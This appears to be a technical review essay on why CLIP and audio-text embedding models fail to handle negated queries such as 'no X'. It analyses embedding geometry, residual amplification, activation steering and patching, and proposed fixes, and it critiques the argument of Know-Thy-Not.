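*Similarity Is Not Logic* ranked photographs by their scores for "a X" and for "no X", where X is an object such as a dog. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. "A X" finds images with the object well, with an AUROC of 0.88. "No X" had an AUROC of 0.11 for finding images without the object, close to the 0.12 it would have if it ranked the images in exactly the same order as "a X".

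Yet negation does change the text embedding. As described earlier, the shifts from "X" to "not X" have a mean cosine of 0.62 across concepts. Their average length is 0.31, which for vectors of length 1 implies a cosine of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X". The negated query is therefore roughly:

t(not X) ≈ 0.95 t(X) + r

Here r is perpendicular to t(X) and has length about 0.31. If image embeddings varied equally in all directions, the two queries' rankings would correlate at about 0.95, so this geometry is enough to explain the 0.94.

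The same embeddings work better when the task is to choose between "X" and "not X" for a single image. That choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

v·t(not X) − v·t(X) = v·[t(not X) − t(X)]

Subtracting one caption's score from the other cancels most of what the two captions share, so the small shift decides the answer. Ranking images by this difference gives an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting the object's absence. Similarly, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) reports that CLIP chose correctly between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether CLIP appears to ignore negation therefore depends partly on which scores the task compares.

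### Gain and alignment

*Similarity Is Not Logic* extends this split to queries about two concepts, A and B. It projects the query's embedding t onto the plane spanned by the embeddings of "a A" and "a B", and calls what is left over the residual:

t = αt_A + ωt_B + t_⊥

An image's score is then the sum of two parts, z_span = v·(αt_A + ωt_B) and z_⊥ = v·t_⊥. The gain is the residual's share of the variance in scores across images:

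G = Var(z_⊥) / [Var(z_span) + Var(z_⊥)]

Alignment is the AUROC from ranking images by z_⊥ alone, and it measures whether the residual orders them correctly. For "not A", the images without A should come first. Gain measures how much the residual affects the ranking.

Suppose that t_A is (1, 0) and "not a dog" is (0.95, 0.31). A photograph with a dog is at (0.3, −0.1), and one without a dog is at (0.2, 0.1). The residual alone gives the second photograph a higher score, so the alignment is perfect. But the total scores are 0.254 and 0.221, so the photograph with the dog still ranks first. Multiplying the residual by 5 changes the scores to 0.13 and 0.345, which reverses the order.

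Amplifying the residual this way raised the AUROC for negation on real images from 12% to about 66%. It could not go much higher because the alignment was only 68%. The best evidence about whether a dog is present lies along t_A, which the residual excludes by construction. Amplification therefore makes the dog's positive contribution relatively small without making it negative.

Alignment also depends on the wording. In a separate analysis, it was 0.65 for "not a X", 0.59 for "without a X" and only 0.53 for "no X". With "no X", there may be very little useful information to amplify, in which case the dot product's failure to use it is only part of the problem. Even for the better-aligned wording, the residual did better than only 80% of random perpendicular directions for a typical concept.

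The residuals for different objects have an average cosine of 0.65, so they share a large component. But using one object's residual to rank images for another object reduced the average alignment from 0.65 to 0.51. The shared component is easy to detect but almost useless for picking out images that lack a particular object, which depends on the component that differs between objects.

Amplification does not help with "neither A nor B". The residual's alignment is 17%, far below chance, and its average score is 0.063 for images with both objects and 0.004 for images with neither. Rewording the query as "not A and not B" makes almost no difference. Reversing the residual's sign would raise the alignment to 83%, but the residual still would not represent "neither". It appears to encode that the query mentioned two objects, and so gives higher scores to images in which they are prominent. A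 residual is whatever the concept vectors do not account for, which may or may not be related to negation.

### One fixed vector cannot name the object

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate them, and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of CLIP's text encoder. At layer 4, accuracy was at least 99% in all three versions of CLIP that they tested. They then used the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as a direction w and moved the activation h towards it at every layer:

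h → (1 − α)h + α|h|w

They tested this by searching 25,000 photographs with 900 queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A model that can interpret images judged whether the top result matched the scene and left out the forbidden object. With α at 0.13, the share of correct top results rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. The gain may be slightly inflated because they chose the α that worked best.

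It is tempting to read this as turning up a general "not" signal, but such a signal can't be enough by itself. Suppose we add a fixed vector n to the final text embedding:

v·(t + n) = v·t + v·n

The extra term v·n depends on the image, not the query. If it is 0.2 for a photograph of a dog and 0.1 for one of a cat, the dog photograph gains 0.1 relative to the cat photograph for both "no dog" and "no cat". Rescaling the query to length 1 afterwards doesn't change the ranking. A fixed vector might still improve results, for instance by favouring uncluttered pictures, but it can't encode which object to exclude.

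Sammani and colleagues' intervention avoids this limit because they also steer earlier layers. The layers that follow can combine the added vector with the object in the query, so the final embedding can change differently for "no dog" and "no cat". To check whether it does, one could compare both queries on both photographs:

D = [s(no dog, cat photo) − s(no dog, dog photo)] + [s(no cat, dog photo) − s(no cat, cat photo)]

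Adding a fixed vector to both final embeddings leaves D unchanged because the extra terms cancel. If steering raises D, at least part of its effect is specific to the object.

Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on negated captions, maps all captions of the form "includes A but not B" to the same point, whatever the objects are. Sammani and colleagues describe a similar collapse for negated captions in general. A probe could perfectly separate the captions at that point from affirmative ones, but their embeddings no longer specify what to look for or what to leave out. For "a kitchen with no fridge", ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet. Only 30.7% of its top results were correct on the 900 queries, well below the original CLIP. On ten queries about unusual scenes, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", it found no correct images.

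The collapse probably depends on the wording. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ConCLIP's AUROC for "no X" was 17%. If all these queries shared one embedding, we would expect an average closer to 50%, since the images would be ranked the same way for every object.

### How negation reaches the final embedding

For negation to exclude a particular object, the text encoder has to combine the negation with that object before it produces the final embedding. Quantmeyer and colleagues used activation patching to look for where this might happen. They took activations from sentences such as "There are no giraffes" and inserted them, one at a time, while the model processed "There are some giraffes".

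When the negated sentence was the wrong caption, inserting the activation at "no" reproduced 69–90% of the natural difference in score in layers 1 to 3, but only 18% at layer 4. By then the last two tokens, the full stop and an end-of-text marker, had become more important. From layer 8 onwards, most of the effect came from the end-of-text marker, whose final activation becomes the embedding.

When the negated sentence was the right caption, the object word also had a large effect. Inserting the activation at its first token reproduced 60% of the difference at layer 4. We would expect this if the encoder combines "no" with the object, although, as with BERT, the object's activation might only contain a trace of the neighbouring word. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) compares how well different layers of the text encoder can learn negation, and fine-tunes the front layers.

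These percentages cover only the cases that CLIP got clearly right, 153 of about 500. But Quantmeyer and colleagues also measured how strongly each attention head responds to "no", and the responses looked similar in successes and failures. The head that responded most strongly was in layer 4. None of the heads that responded noticeably to "no" had a correlation above 0.2 with CLIP's success.

The image seemed to matter more. CLIP did better when the object took up more of the picture. The correlation between the object's size and CLIP's margin was 0.32, and accuracy was 85% for objects that filled at least a tenth of the image. Some failures on negation may therefore be failures to detect the object, which no change to the text embedding would fix.

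### The same failure with sounds

Models that match text to audio use the same kind of score. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions like those of Alhamoud and colleagues. On recordings from the AudioCaps data set, the models chose the correct answer 67–85% of the time when it was affirmative, but only 0.2–1.1% of the time when it was a negation.

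They also made 1,000 pairs of clips to study the failure under controlled conditions. Both clips in a pair had the same two background sounds. One also had a third sound, Y, and the other had a different sound of similar type and loudness in its place. The table shows results for the query "P, with no Y", where P names the background sounds. CLAP is an audio version of CLIP, and WAVE-7B is a newer model built on a language model:

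| Measure | CLAP (mean of five versions) | WAVE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change from removing "no", relative to replacing one sound | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of queries that negate different sounds | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of queries after replacing one sound | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Score advantage of the clip with Y, for "with Y" | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| Score advantage of the clip with Y, for "with no Y" | 0.018 | 0.016 |

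The first row compares changes in cosine distance. The second row compares queries that mention the same three sounds but differ in which one they negate. Their embeddings are more similar than those of queries that mention different sounds, so the embeddings record which sounds a query mentions better than which one it negates.

The last two rows show a slightly different result. In CLAP, adding "no" removes three quarters of the advantage of the clip with the forbidden sound. The text embedding moves only a little, and although much of that movement is in the right direction, it isn't enough to reverse the ranking.

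An obvious remedy is to subtract some of the forbidden sound's own vector from the query:

e* = e(query) − λe(Y)

This correction depends on the object, unlike a fixed "not" vector. If e(Y) alone separated the two clips by 0.072, as "P, with Y" does, a λ of 0.25 would be enough to cancel the wrong clip's average advantage in CLAP.

Kuan and Lee tried λ = 0.2 on the ordinary benchmarks. WAVE-7B's accuracy on the AudioCaps questions rose from 43.5% to 54.5%, but the other models gained at most 3.5 percentage points. In searches of the whole collection, the share of queries with the right clip in the top five rose by only 1.2 points on average. A larger λ helped some models, but very large values made every model's results much worse. WAVE-7B's share fell from 75.2% without subtraction to 2.3% at λ = 8, where the query consisted mostly of an instruction to avoid one sound.

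Kuan and Lee conclude that the limited gains reflect a deeper weakness in the embedding space. The search results are weak evidence for this, because an ordinary collection probably has few clips that contain the forbidden sound but otherwise match the whole description. If no such clip ranks near the top, even perfect exclusion can't improve the result much. Applying the subtraction to the 1,000 controlled pairs would be a better test.

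### Can a single text vector reject an object?

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that the problem is inherent in using one vector for the query. In their model, each concept has its own direction e_c, all perpendicular to one another. An image's component along e_c is positive if the concept is present and zero if it is absent. For the query "a cat without a dog", let β be the text embedding's component along the dog direction. If two photographs of a cat differ only in that the second also contains a dog with strength a, then:

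s(without dog) − s(with dog) = −aβ

The photograph without the dog scores higher only if β is negative. CLIP's contrastive training pulls each text towards its matching image. Images that match "a cat without a dog" have no dog component, so training pulls β towards zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single text vector can at best ignore the dog ("dilution") and can never penalise it ("rejection").

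The conclusion doesn't follow even in their own model, because a single vector can express rejection. The vector (e_cat − e_dog)/√2, which has length 1 and a β of −0.71, gives a score of 0.71 to a photograph of a cat and 0 to a photograph with a cat and a dog in equal strength.

A single text vector can find images without X in the real CLIP as well. *Similarity Is Not Logic* estimates the probability p that an image contains X from its score for "a X", then ranks the images by 1 − p. This finds images without X with an AUROC of 88.7%. Because p always rises with the score, scoring the images against the single text vector −t_X gives the same ranking.

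The claim about training has a gap too, because it covers only half of the contrastive loss. The loss also pushes each text away from the other images in the batch:

L = −s(q, i⁺)/τ + log Σⱼ exp[s(q, iⱼ)/τ]

Here i⁺ is the matching image, the sum covers every image in the batch, and τ is a constant. If pⱼ is the share of image j in the sum and aⱼ is its dog component, the slope of the loss with respect to β is:

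∂L/∂β = (1/τ) Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

This slope is positive whenever another image in the batch contains a dog. Training then lowers β, which can continue to fall below zero.

Kim and colleagues argue that training on mismatched examples would teach the model a generic "without" vector, which would have the same limit as the fixed vector above. But they assume that the text encoder adds up one vector per word, and no training could make such an encoder's negation specific to an object. CLIP's encoder is not quite like that, since its residuals worked for their own objects and not for others.

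Kim and colleagues also claim that later corrections to the text embedding can't push β below zero. They mean the method in *Seeing what's not there*, by Aggarwal, More and colleagues, which removes the negated concept's direction from the query. They write the corrected β as (1 − λ)β. A λ of 1 gives zero, but their reimplementation used 1.9, which gives −0.9β.

Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a corrected text vector and subtracts a separate penalty from the score when the image appears to contain the forbidden object. They tested it on collections in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the forbidden one. With the largest encoder they tried, mean average precision (100% when all the correct images come first) was 61.5% for the plain query, 78.6% with the corrected vector and 87.1% with the penalty added. *Not Just What's There* (2026) also suppresses the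 match with the negated concept at the scoring stage.

The penalty clearly helps, perhaps because it adjusts its threshold to each image, which a single vector can't do. But we can't tell whether the corrected vector's score of 78.6% reflects dilution or some rejection of the forbidden object. Between 20% and 50% of the images in each collection contain that object, so a random order would score between about 50% and 80%, and we don't have the exact figure for these collections.

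Kim and colleagues' argument works better as an explanation of why training rarely produces rejection. The push below zero is strong only when a batch contains a close mismatch, such as a picture of a cat with a dog and the caption "a cat without a dog". Few captions can supply such a mismatch. According to *Know "No" Better* (2025), only about 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a data set widely used to train open versions of CLIP, contain a negation term, and many of those negations have no clear connection to the picture.

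Fine-tuning on negated captions has not solved the problem either. In the test with "no X", five fine-tuned versions of CLIP had AUROCs of 9% to 19%, compared with 11% for the original CLIP and 89% for −t_X. A vector in the embedding space can therefore exclude the object, but none of these text encoders reliably produces such a vector from a query containing "no".
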